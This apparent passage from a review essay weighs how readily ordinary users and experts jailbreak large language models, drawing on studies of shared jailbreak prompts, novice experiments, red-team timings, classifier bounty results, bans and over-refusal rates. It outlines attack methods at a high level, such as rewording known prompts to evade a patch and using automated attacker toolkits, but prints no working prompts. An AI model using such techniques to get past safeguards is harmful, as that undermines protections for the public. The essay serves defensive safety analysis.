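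Readable prompts can be fragile too. In *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context*, Das, Raff and Gaur (2024) claim that any user could produce their readable attacks with little training. But they concede that changing any word of the key phrase would break the attack, and that model updates can make a working attack fail overnight.

### Jailbreaks that people share

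For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared jailbreaks only once, while 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. These figures cover only the people who posted prompts, and nobody knows how many others copied them.

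The researchers grouped similarly worded prompts into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts each. On average, these smaller families came from two accounts and people shared versions of them over 42 days, while the larger families came from 24 accounts and were shared over 208 days. These periods may differ from how long any version worked. Effective prompts probably spread further, but wide sharing also makes them easier for developers to find, so some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts publicly.

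Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the prompts, taken from 11 large families, on questions about 13 forbidden topics. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time with an average prompt and 99.8% with the best one. But it also answered 41.0% of the time with no jailbreak, partly because the topics included legal opinions and political lobbying. The average copied prompt raised the answer rate by 27.5 percentage points.

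Most of the jailbreaks people shared were aimed at ChatGPT, yet the best of the 55 reached 91.0% on Google's PaLM 2 and 95.0% on Vicuna, compared with 52.8% and 47.7% for plain questions. These transfer rates are high, but picking the best of 55 prompts for each model inflates them.

OpenAI then released an update in November 2023 that cut the success rate of 39 of the 55 prompts to below 10%. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the defence probably detected particular wordings. Newer safeguards may be much better at detecting the idea behind a prompt.

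### What happened when novices tried

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. Half were novices, meaning they rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 out of 10 or lower. Everyone had used ChatGPT before. They could try as many times as they liked, but the researchers showed them no examples.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Small changes to the request also failed. Many novices later succeeded with approaches they thought of themselves, including some that the researchers hadn't found among 448 jailbreak prompts from the internet. Others never succeeded. The self-rated experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often.

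Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made no statistically significant difference ($p = 0.12$). This is weak evidence about how much AI help would matter now, because the comparison had only 46 people on each side and used an assistant from several model generations ago.

Persistence could evidently make up for a lack of expertise against GPT-3.5. But fake news is a fairly mild request, and GPT-3.5 had much weaker safeguards than current models have on topics such as biological weapons, so the novices' results shouldn't be generalized to those topics.

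### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that, in practice, people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and some of the others used tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed just 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

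The underlying argument is that attackers use the easiest method that works, so they turn to gradient-based optimisation only when guessing fails. This applies even more strongly to chatbots, where guessing just means typing a sentence. It also implies that better safeguards could push more attackers towards optimisation.

The evidence that almost no attackers compute gradients is incomplete. An incident database can't include attacks that nobody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites their work rather than new incidents. Even if the claim is true, one person who computes gradients can post the resulting attack for everyone else to use.

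### How long experts need

The time experts need to jailbreak a system gives a rough idea of how hard it would be for ordinary users. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes on the first system and in just over seven hours on the second.

Those times understate the difference. On the first system, the testers used a publicly known weakness, which an ordinary user might have been able to look up. The second required a new attack, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop something similar.

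This progress is very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's red team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems.

Davies attributes the gains mainly to investment in safeguards. In data from a public contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

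More recent results are similarly uneven. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000.

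An individual can afford $300, but an ordinary user might not know how to spend it on an attack. The $14,000 figure is the extent of FAR.AI's search, not the minimum cost of an attack. AISI's testers, who had inside information, had already jailbroken GPT-5.6.

### Classifiers, bans and bad answers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of a safeguard of the same name, which uses separate models to check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trains these models on machine-written examples based on a list of rules about what is allowed. In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a single jailbreak that got Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86%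 to 4.4%.

Anthropic then let the public attack that version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one by using a universal jailbreak. Most participants were probably more motivated and skilled than ordinary users, so it is reassuring that almost 99% of them failed to get all eight answers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several later designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

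| System | Attack messages | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Quick check, then a stricter one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The production version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per message, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability, which is very little evidence. If it were as vulnerable as the second system in the table, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Ordinary users are unlikely to make that effort, but they could copy the jailbreaks.

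Real attackers also risk losing their accounts. Participants in the public test sent an average of about 885 messages each, and Anthropic neither banned them nor changed the classifiers in response. If a real service had a 1% chance of banning someone after each suspicious message, a person who sent 885 would have about a 1 in 7,300 chance of keeping the account, while a person who tried a shared prompt five times would have a 95% chance. Bans therefore do much more to stop people from inventing jailbreaks than from copying them. Finding and blocking shared prompts quickly is the better defence against copying.

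A successful jailbreak may also make a model's answers less accurate, as earlier work on this "jailbreak tax" found. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks designed to get past classifiers and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. A novice is less likely than an expert to notice the errors. But this loss of accuracy isn't a dependable protection, because the universal jailbreaks that AISI found preserved nearly all of a model's accuracy.

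### What misuse figures show

Developers' published figures on misuse don't show how many people succeed with jailbreaks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to help them move through a network they had already broken into.

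The share of these accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The least skilled users tried about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This suggests that AI is narrowing the gap in what people can attempt, but it doesn't show that novices carried out the techniques equally well. The cases may not be typical, because Anthropic chose ones with enough detail to analyse, and the summary doesn't include the share that involved a jailbreak.

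Total bans have risen much faster. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. But the company also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from unsupported countries. The almost eightfold rise in six months could reflect better detection, more users or stricter enforcement as well as more misuse.

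### Why the threat could be larger

The safeguards above protect only models that a developer hosts. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't ban them or patch the copy, and AISI reports that people can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that attackers would still want to jailbreak commercial models, because open models were weaker and the larger ones needed expensive hardware. The first reason is less convincing now, because AISI finds that leading open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

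Most ordinary users still can't run such a model, but they could use one that someone else hosts. Shen and colleagues noticed an early form of this in 2023, when people began packaging jailbreak prompts with models and offering them as a service on websites. A customer needs no skill, and if the developer bans an account, it is likely to be the seller's.

Open models can also help attackers target closed ones. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems.

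AI assistants may matter most, because they can supply the skill that ordinary users lack. Yu and colleagues built an early system that automatically revised 766 prompts that had previously failed, and 729 of them then produced harmful content. Current models are harder targets. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests using HackAgent, a free toolkit that sets one language model to attack another. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the researchers concluded that overall figures understate the remaining weaknesses. A user of such a toolkit still has to install it, pay for both models and avoid a ban, but doesn't need to know how to write a jailbreak.

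Large numbers of users can also make up for a low success rate. Suppose 100,000 people copy a prompt that works for 1% of them, while 100 experts each have a 90% chance of succeeding with their own attacks. The copiers would succeed 1,000 times and the experts about 90 times. The experts would probably do more harm per success, since they are more likely to get past strong safeguards and to know what to do with the answer. The copiers also rely on a single prompt, so a developer could prevent most of their successes by blocking it early.

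### Failures that nobody intended

People can also trigger some of these failures by accident. They are unlikely to type an optimised suffix unintentionally, but they write stories, play characters and mention their jobs every day. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories. A long, innocent role-play could therefore cause a model to produce output it was trained to avoid, much as a deliberate jailbreak does.

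There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The phishing study offers a partial parallel. Most of the pages that confused the detector were merely unfamiliar to it, and although their creators meant to deceive people, many may not have been trying to fool a machine-learning model. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, so a curious user could get such an answer just by asking.

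Someone with no hostile intent is unlikely to act on instructions for a weapon. Ordinary users are more likely to be harmed themselves, for instance by relying on health advice that the developer meant the model to withhold.

Because attacks resemble ordinary prompts, safeguards also make the opposite error and block harmless users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, an 87% reduction from the first version. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless queries, down from about 3,800.
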